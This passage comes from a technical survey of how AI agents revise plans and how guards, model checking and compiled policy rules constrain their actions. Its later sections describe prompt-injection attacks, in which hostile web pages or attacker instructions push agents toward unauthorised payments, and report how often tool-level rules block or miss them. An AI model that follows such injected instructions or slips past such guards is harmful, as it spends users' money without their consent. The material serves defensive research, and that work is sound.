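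The two findings are consistent because the 30 *DynaRev* tasks involved only additions. Nothing the user had said became false, so the agents had nothing outdated to follow. Like Chowdhury's example, the findings suggest that agents should handle additions differently from revisions and retractions.

*DynaRev*'s researchers also compared ways of continuing after a change, using DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The score is the average share of requirements that the agent met.

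| After each change | Score | Actions |
|---|---|---|
| Continue with everything as it is | 0.647 | 50.3 |
| Rewrite all the instructions as one request | 0.718 | 44.9 |
| Clear the history but keep the browser open | 0.648 | 53.6 |
| Clear the history and rewrite the instructions | 0.663 | 52.8 |
| Clear the history and restart the browser | 0.586 | 59.7 |
| Clear the history, restart the browser and rewrite the instructions | 0.525 | 61.5 |

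Restarting the browser lowered the score because the agent lost its progress on the websites. Keeping that progress and restating the request worked best. Chowdhury found something similar in a small test with GPT-5. The agent passed 11% of the tasks whether it restarted or kept both the state of the environment and the full message history. It passed 52% when it kept the state but received a summary of what it had done and what remained instead of the full history.

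Clearing the history made little difference on *DynaRev*, but it was the most useful of three additions for four of the five coding agents that Huang and colleagues tested. Even with all three additions, none of the five scored above 18% on the combined measure.

Zhang and colleagues left the history in place and added a list of requirements that still applied. After each message, a model updated the list, removing withdrawn requirements and any conclusions that depended on them. The average score rose from 0.37 to 0.47, and a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.55. But the researchers couldn't show that their list worked better than an ordinary recap using the same number of model calls. Restating the current request may therefore matter more than the exact form of the record.

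### Repair, replan or abandon

A plan can also fail when the user hasn't changed anything, for instance because a hotel closes. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, sets out a decision theory for this situation. The agent can repair the plan and keep what still works, make a new plan, or give up and perhaps hand the problem to a person. The payoffs are:

```
repair  = V − quality lost − cost of repair − σ × actions changed by repair
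replan  = V − cost of replanning − σ × actions changed by replanning
abandon = W
```

*V* is the value of the best plan still available, and *W* is the value of giving up. Repair has a term for lost quality because a repaired plan may be worse than a new one. The penalty for changing one action in a plan that others rely on is σ (sigma). For example, if the user has told a friend which hotel to meet at, changing the hotel means sending another message and perhaps missing the meeting.

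Suppose the best trip is worth 100 and giving up is worth 80. Repairing the plan subtracts 2, makes the trip itself worth 10 less and changes two actions. Replanning subtracts 5 and changes eight actions.

| Price per changed action | Repair | Replan | Abandon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 88 | **95** | 80 |
| 1 | 86 | **87** | 80 |
| 2 | **84** | 79 | 80 |

When nobody depends on the plan, the agent should replan. When each change costs 2, it should keep the worse trip. The price at which repair and replanning are equally good is:

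`σ* = (quality lost + cost of repair − cost of replanning) / (extra actions changed by replanning)`

Here it is (10 + 2 − 5) / (8 − 2), or about 1.17.

The best choice also depends on how much of the plan the disruption has damaged. Tewari measures damage as the share of the remaining actions that the agent has to check again. As damage increases, repair takes more work, produces a worse plan and changes more actions, while the payoff from replanning stays the same. Repair is better when there is almost no damage, so there is at most one threshold at which replanning becomes better. The agent should repair below that threshold and replan above it. If replanning is worth less than giving up, the agent should repair as long as repair is worth more than *W*, the value of giving up, and otherwise abandon the goal.

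With Tewari's baseline figures, for a plan with 30 remaining actions, replanning beats repair above about 32% damage if changes carry no penalty, and above about 65% if each changed action carries a penalty of 0.25. When that penalty exceeds about 0.67, repair is better at any level of damage.

Bratman gave two reasons for sticking to plans: thinking takes time, and other people rely on what we have decided. In Tewari's model, if replanning takes no time and changes carry no penalty, the best policy is to make a new plan after every disturbance. Tewari argues that as language models make planning faster, designers will have to add an explicit penalty for changes or accept agents that constantly rewrite their plans.

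That conclusion assumes that replanning reliably finds the best plan. In Paglieri and colleagues' tests, agents did worse when they planned at every step, even ignoring the cost of planning, so an agent whose planner makes mistakes has another reason to keep a working plan. An extension of Tewari's model includes a chance that replanning fails, which has the same effect as a higher replanning cost.

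In a version of the model with repeated disruptions, each repair adds to "patch debt", a running penalty for the awkwardness of working with a much-amended plan. The agent tolerates some mismatch between plan and world because every revision also carries a penalty. When it does revise, it repairs the plan at first, then eventually rebuilds it if the debt can grow large enough to outweigh the extra penalty for a new plan. Tewari assumes that repairs always add to this debt, though some repairs make a plan simpler.

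According to the paper's disclosure, Tewari works at Omega Venture Partners, an investment firm that focuses on AI, and may hold investments whose value the paper's themes could affect. The evidence is proofs and numerical checks, including 1.6 million evaluations of randomly generated cases with no violations. These checks support the mathematics but can't establish that real agents have costs of this shape, and Tewari ran no trials with agents.

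### How far the damage spreads

The amount of damage depends on how the plan fits together. If one action fails, the agent has to check that action and everything that depends on it, directly or through other actions. Chowdhury's code follows the same kind of dependencies when it decides which finished steps to patch or discard. When every action is equally likely to fail, the average number to check is:

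`average affected = 1 + R / n`

Here *n* is the number of actions, and *R* is the number of pairs in which one action depends on the other. The 1 counts the broken action itself. Each pair adds one affected action when its earlier member fails, so *R*/*n* is the average number of actions that depend on the broken one.

A plan for a trip might have twelve actions. If they form a single chain, each action depends on all the earlier ones, which makes 12 × 11 / 2 = 66 dependent pairs. One failure then affects 1 + 66/12 = 6.5 actions on average, including the one that failed. If they form three separate chains of four, such as flights, hotels and museum tickets, each chain has 4 × 3 / 2 = 6 pairs, for a total of 18, and one failure affects 1 + 18/12 = 2.5 actions on average. If all twelve are independent, a failure affects only the action that failed.

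An agent with the single chain therefore reaches its replanning threshold after much less initial damage. Designers can compute this average before the agent starts and, where the task allows, prefer plans with more separate parts.

The figures are worst cases. If the Astoria closes and the hotel next door has a room, the dinner reservation round the corner can stay, even though it depended on the location. The formula also treats all failures as equally likely, but a designer may know which ones to expect. A hotel assistant whose users often change their minds about location could filter by rating before location. The airport message would then invalidate one filter instead of two, although the plan would still be a single chain with the same average.

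### Testing the threshold against broken itineraries

Tewari compares the theory with a benchmark by Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Replan, Repair, or Edit?*. They took complete itineraries and made flights, hotels or attractions unavailable, in 500 cases with one disruption and 200 with two or three at once. They compared three methods:

- **Full replanning**: a language model extracts the requirements from the request, and a solver builds a new itinerary without trying to preserve the old one.
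- **Hierarchical repair**: a program without a language model treats the itinerary as a tree of tasks and subtasks. It replaces the part around the failure and moves up to a larger part if that doesn't work.
- **Local editing**: a language model adds, replaces or deletes individual items.

The table gives the results with Gemini 3.8 Flash for the two methods that use a model. The share of the plan kept is calculated only from successful revisions.

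| Method | Success, one disruption | Success, two or three | Plan kept, one disruption | Plan kept, two or three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full replanning | 97.0% | 93.0% | 65% | 57% |
| Hierarchical repair | 96.8% | 89.0% | 93% | 87% |
| Local editing | 87.8% | 67.0% | 93% | 86% |

The results roughly match what Tewari predicts. Repair and replanning succeeded almost equally often after one disruption, and replanning succeeded more often after several. Repair also kept far more of the original trip, so it would be the better choice after a single disruption if changes counted against a plan at all. With DeepSeek V4 Flash or Qwen 3.8 Flash, replanning succeeded less often than hierarchical repair in both sets of cases, which fits the idea that an unreliable planner makes replanning less worthwhile.

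However, this is weak support for a threshold. Replanning led by eight cases out of 200 after several disruptions. The repair program ran out of time in 12 of its 22 failures, so a limit longer than five minutes might have removed that lead. The cases with several disruptions also used different itineraries, which Yuan and colleagues didn't match for difficulty. They counted disruptions instead of measuring how much of each plan depended on them, and Tewari placed their results on the theory's graph by judgement, without fitting any numbers.

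The benchmark also tests whether agents recognise when to give up. In 125 of the cases with one disruption, no itinerary could meet the request because a required hotel was unavailable. The method that uses no model recognised all of these cases, as did the other two methods when they ran on Gemini. Replanning with DeepSeek recognised only 68% of them, and local editing with Qwen only 48%. In Tewari's theory, the agent compares the value of giving up with the value of the best plan still available, but these two agents often failed to detect that no plan was available.

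## Proving and testing properties of a cycle

A planner that successfully revises 97% of broken itineraries could do anything with the other 3%. This matters little if the agent only displays a bad plan, but much more if it spends the user's money. For some behaviour, a developer wants to know what happens in every run, including runs nobody has tried. How far the developer can know this depends on the kind of property.

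| Kind | Example for the hotel assistant | What would reveal a violation |
|---|---|---|
| Form | Every booking request names a hotel and gives valid dates | The request itself |
| Safety | The assistant never books a hotel unless it believes the price is within budget | One bad booking |
| Progress | If a suitable hotel stays available, the assistant eventually books one | No run of limited length, since the booking may still come |
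| Truth of beliefs | Whenever the assistant believes the price is within budget, it is | A comparison with the actual bill |

The Utah agent's check that a belief called `denominator` exists is only a check of form.

### A guard on the booking

In symbols, with *h* standing for any hotel, the safety rule in the table is:

`always ( book(h) → BEL(price(h) ≤ budget) )`

A developer can enforce it with a guard inside the function that makes bookings:

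```
to book hotel h:
    if the belief base has no price for h, refuse
    if that price is above the budget, refuse
    send the booking to the website
```

Only the last line can send a booking, and the program reaches it only after both tests have passed. Therefore, whenever the program sends a booking, the belief base contains a price within budget, regardless of how the assistant chose the hotel. This proof assumes that the assistant has no other way to book, such as a general web browser, and that nothing changes the stored price or the budget between the tests and the last line.

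The guard does not ensure that the user stays within budget. Suppose the user has 250 euros for two nights, and the code stores the Astoria's nightly rate of 140 euros as the price of the whole stay. Both tests pass and the bill is 280 euros. The bill could also exceed the budget if the hotel raised its price after the search. In both cases the assistant obeys the rule, because the rule concerns only what the assistant believes. Rao and Georgeff could infer facts from beliefs only by adding an axiom that everything the agent believes is true. A developer might instead send a maximum total with the booking, if the website will refuse to charge more.

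An assistant that never books anything also obeys the rule perfectly, which is why developers need progress properties as well.

### Exploring every path

The proof was easy because the guard is three lines long. A BDI program is harder to check by hand because an action may depend on many plans, beliefs and messages. In *model checking*, a software tool takes the agent's program and a model of its environment, follows every path the two can take together, and reports any path that breaks the property.

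Suppose a programmer leaves out the guard and adds `within_budget(Hotel)` to the conditions of the AgentSpeak booking plan. The plan passes every test in which prices stay the same. A model checker would also try the path on which the price check shows an increase. On that path, the assistant would book a hotel it now believes is too expensive, because Jason does not recheck a plan's conditions after selecting it.

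The programmer could add the test `?within_budget(Hotel)` just before `reserve`. That still leaves a gap, because the test and the booking are separate steps and Jason takes in percepts between steps. The guard closes this gap by putting the test and the booking into a single action.

Following every path takes a lot of computation. Ten percepts that can each be true or false have 1,024 combinations, which give more than a billion possible sequences over three steps. A model checker saves work by skipping situations it has already explored, but there can still be too many for any computer to check.

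### Twelve hours to verify one vehicle

*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (Kamali, Dennis and colleagues, 2016) applies model checking to a BDI agent that controls a road vehicle. In a platoon, a professional driver leads and the other vehicles follow automatically, about five metres apart. To join, a vehicle sends the leader a request, and the leader has another vehicle open a gap and then sends an agreement. The joining vehicle's driver changes lane, and the agent switches on automatic speed control. Once the vehicle is close enough to the one in front, the agent also switches on automatic steering.

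The researchers used AJPF, a model checker for BDI programs, to prove several safety properties of the joining agent. One is that a vehicle that never believes the leader has agreed never starts the lane change:

`always ( GOAL(join) ∧ ¬BEL(agreed) ) → always ¬change_lane`

Another proved property is that the agent never switches on automatic steering if it never believes it is close enough to the vehicle in front. The researchers also proved that if the vehicle asks to join, eventually believes the leader has agreed, and is not yet in the right lane, it eventually starts the lane change. This progress property does not guarantee a lane change if the leader never answers.

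Verifying the agent took around 12 hours. AJPF tries every combination of incoming beliefs and messages, so checking a whole platoon was infeasible. AJPF also cannot handle timing. For these tasks, Kamali and colleagues built a simpler model by hand, with a leader and three vehicles, and checked it with another program, Uppaal, in less than three seconds per property. They showed, for example, that a vehicle receives an agreement only after its neighbour has opened the gap, and that joining takes between 50 and 90 seconds. Those limits depend on engineers' estimates, such as 15 to 25 seconds for a lane change, and on the assumption that the leader handles one request at a time.

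A theorem combines the two sets of results. When the researchers checked the single agent, they removed the time limits from the model of its surroundings, so a message that in reality arrives within three seconds could arrive after any delay in the model. This adds possible behaviours without removing any, so a safety rule that holds for all of them also holds for the real ones.

AJPF checked the same agent code that drove the simulated vehicle, so no error could arise from translating the code into a model. But the proofs do not cover the steering and speed controllers, and they hold only if the model of the environment is correct. The vehicle could start an unsafe lane change without breaking the rule if a faulty radio message made it believe the leader had agreed. *Modular Verification of Vehicle Platooning with Respect to Decisions, Space and Time* (Kamali, Linker and Fisher, 2018) later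 added a model of the road space each vehicle needs or claims.

The verified code also lacks two procedures for delayed communication, one to keep the platoon safe during a short delay and one to dissolve it after a serious failure. AJPF could not verify any property when these were included. The exhaustive proof therefore covers ordinary joining and leaving, but not some of the situations where a platoon is most likely to need protection.

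### Deriving plans that reach the goal

A developer can also start from the goal and have a program derive plans that achieve it. *Generating Plans for Belief-Desire-Intention (BDI) Agents Using Alternating-Time Temporal Logic (ATL)* does this with formulas such as:

`⟨⟨A⟩⟩ F goal`

This means the group of agents *A* has a strategy that will eventually make the goal true, whatever the other agents do. The tool ATLantis passes the formula to a model checker, which looks for such a strategy. If the checker finds one, ATLantis turns it into an AgentSpeak plan.

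In the test game, two agents on a small grid must mine a treasure together, and each can mine only once. They might not know their own position or their partner's. ATLantis prepares a plan for every combination of what an agent knows and what it still considers possible. For one agent this came to 11,025 plans, and the results took just under five minutes to compute. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of facts, and nobody has tried the tool on a larger problem.

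The plans are guaranteed to work only if the model of the environment is correct and deterministic, meaning that the same action in the same situation always has the same result. A booking website that sometimes times out breaks this condition.

Uncertainty weakens the guarantee further. Under the paper's definition, a goal is achievable if each situation the agent considers possible has an action that would succeed, even if the actions differ. Suppose the user has a voucher that is valid at either the Astoria or the Bristol, and the assistant cannot find out which. The goal counts as achievable because a correct booking exists in both cases, but the assistant doesn't know which one to make. In the game, the agents reduce this problem by choosing a new plan whenever they learn more about their positions.

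### Seventeen drones that lost their formation

When a system is too large to check exhaustively, developers can run it many times in a simulator. But if they rewrite the agents for the simulator, they test a different program from the one they will use. Baiardi, Burattini and colleagues (2026) avoided this in *Testing BDI-based Multi-Agent Systems using Discrete Event Simulation* by running unchanged JaKtA agents both in a simulator and as an ordinary program. The agents get the time, random numbers and messages through a common interface, so the simulator can control all three and repeat a failed run exactly.

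In *discrete-event simulation*, the clock jumps from one event to the next. The designer has to decide how much of an agent's cycle counts as a single event, during which nothing else can happen. Researchers compared three choices, using a leader drone and 16 followers that were supposed to form a circle around it as it moved. Each drone ran about one cycle per second.

| One event contains | Did the circle hold? |
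|---|---|
| A full cycle of every drone | Yes |
| A full cycle of one drone | Yes, if the cycles were regular |
| One phase of one drone's cycle (sensing, deliberating or acting) | No |

The drone program was deliberately simple and worked only if the drones stayed closely synchronised. This fault did not appear under the first two choices because nothing could change while a drone was deliberating. With the finest-grained events, a drone could act on a position that was out of date. Running two cycles per second solved the problem unless the timing was very irregular.

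The researchers then ran the same agents as parallel threads on a desktop computer, still simulating the drones' movements. As in the finest simulation, the drones failed to settle into the right positions.

A test of the hotel assistant could miss a similar fault. If the simulator treats reading a price, calling the model and booking as one event, the price can never change while the model is reasoning. Splitting the cycle into separate events lets the test include that case, but the simulator still tries only a sample of the possible runs. Baiardi and colleagues ran each setting 100 times, which can expose a common fault but cannot rule out a rare one.

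### What survives when a model chooses the action

A language model is far too large for AJPF to explore. A developer can instead reuse the method that removed the time limits from the platoon's messages, and assume that each call to the model may return any text. Anything proved under this assumption holds for every model, even if a hostile web page has manipulated the model's output.

| Property | Does it survive? |
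|---|---|
| Form | Yes, if code rejects every malformed request |
| Safety | Yes, if every booking has to pass the guard |
| Progress | No, since the model might request the same search forever |
| Truth of beliefs | No, and the guard did not ensure it before |

The proof of the safety rule does not change, because it does not depend on how the assistant chooses a hotel. But the rule can fail to protect the user's budget if the model also writes the belief base. A model that could return any text might record the Astoria's price as one euro, and the guard would then approve the booking. To prevent this, only code that reads the website's response should store prices, and only the user should be able to change the budget.

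Code can still guarantee a limited kind of progress by ending the run without relying on the model. Nowaczyk recommends budgets and termination conditions that stop an agent from calling tools endlessly. After 50 calls, for instance, the harness could stop the assistant and either tell the user that no room has been booked or run a handwritten plan that tries the cheapest qualifying hotel.

When a property depends on the model, developers have to either assume that the model succeeds or measure how often it does. Chowdhury's guarantees for revised plans, for example, assume that the model classifies the user's message correctly. Even an assistant that completes 100 out of 100 independent tests could have a true failure rate of about 3%, and the result applies only to tasks like those tested.

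### Compiling a written policy into rules

Several recent systems place guards in front of an agent's tools. In *NOMOS*, Yu, Kim and Choi (2026) use a language model to translate each clause of a company's written policy into rules, using a fixed list of conditions that people have prepared. Code then checks the rules for defects. While the agent works, ordinary code compares each proposed action with the rules and blocks any violation. It takes facts only from tool results and the user's own messages, so the agent cannot get past a rule by claiming that the user has agreed.

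The researchers tested the system on simulated customer service for an airline and a shop, with the open model Gemma 4 26B as the agent. They measured the violations using a separate set of handwritten rules.

| Domain | Rules enforced | Changes that broke policy | Tasks completed | Completed without a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline | No | 66.3% | 39.2% | 32.4% |
| Airline | Yes | 2.6% | 47.6% | 47.6% |
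| Shop | No | 30.8% | 52.4% | 41.0% |
| Shop | Yes | 6.9% | 50.2% | 47.8% |

The first column of percentages covers only actions that change something, such as a cancellation. With the rules in force, the airline agent took about a third as many of these actions but completed at least as many tasks, so the lower violation rate did not come from doing less useful work. The violation rates without enforcement depend partly on how the policies are interpreted. Both policies require the user to confirm before a change, and the researchers required a new confirmation for each change. If one "yes" can cover several announced changes, these rates are 36.8% and 13.6%, and the shop's gain in tasks completed without a violation almost disappears.

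The system still missed some violations and blocked some actions that the policy allows. The model found rules in only six of the airline policy's eight sections and eight of the shop's twelve. More than half of the shop's remaining violations involved two clauses for which the model had written no rule. The model also turned the sentence "Basic economy flights cannot be modified" into a rule that stopped customers from upgrading their cabin, which another clause permits.

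The shop's policy tells the agent to identify the customer before doing anything else. The model proposed a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had done this. The rule would have stopped all progress because it also blocked the two tools the agent needed to identify the customer. The system's checks removed those two tools from the rule. In a separate trial without any checks, eight of the 14 airline rules and three of the five shop rules could not work properly. The deadlock check looks at one rule at a time, so it would miss two rules that each block the tool the other needs.

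Handwritten rules have similar problems. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, wrote four checks, called gates, for the same airline test. With the gates, GPT-4o mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%. Almost all the gain came from a gate on cancellations, which was right all 161 times it blocked an action. A gate on baggage changes was wrong 40 times out of 42. On one task, a gate kept blocking the agent, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts.

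The program also lets an action through if a gate crashes. This keeps a programming error from blocking legitimate work, but the safety rule then holds only while the gate's code works. If a gate on payments crashes, the program should block the payment.

### Cases the authors did not foresee

One objection to written rules is that they cover only the cases their writers thought of. *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) provides some evidence for this. Each of its rules specifies an event, a condition to check and a response, such as stopping the agent or asking the user. With handwritten rules, an agent controlling a household robot carried out none of the test's hazardous tasks, and its success on safe tasks fell only from 58.6% to 54.3%. But the researchers had written those rules from descriptions of the hazards in the test. When OpenAI's o1 wrote the rules from a sample of cases,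 about 96% of the actions the rules stopped were hazardous, but the rules caught only 71% of the hazards.

The usual reply is that rules can block whatever they do not explicitly allow. One of the robot's rules lists things that may get wet, such as houseplants, and stops the robot from pouring water onto anything else. This rule protects a laptop even if nobody thought of laptops when writing it. The hotel guard likewise blocks a booking when the belief base has no price. A rule that blocked only bookings with prices known to be too high would let the assistant book a hotel whose price it had never checked.

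Rules that block attacks can also lower an agent's success on ordinary tasks, by an amount that depends on the work. In a simulated bank, Yu and colleagues allowed payments only to recipients whom the user had named or who already appeared in the account's history. This rule and two others blocked the agent in all 183 runs in which it tried to use an attacker's account or password. The agent's success on ordinary tasks fell from 79.2% to 70.8%. In a simulated Slack workspace, similar rules also stopped every attack, but success on ordinary tasks fell from 90.5% to 14.3%. Slack users often ask an agent to act on links, people or channels it must find for itself, and the rules could not distinguish these from an attacker's.

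The bank's rules had a gap too. In eight of 288 runs under the standard attack, the agent followed an attacker's instruction to make a payment but sent the money to someone in the account's history, which the rules allowed.

Blocking by default therefore suits actions that are few, serious and easy to describe. The hotel assistant can search freely but should need positive evidence before it books, cancels or pays. Blocking by default still doesn't enforce requirements that nobody has written down. If the user's mother uses a wheelchair and no rule mentions lifts, the assistant can book her a fourth-floor room that is well within budget but in a hotel with only stairs. Asking the user to confirm the booking would help only if the message mentioned the stairs.
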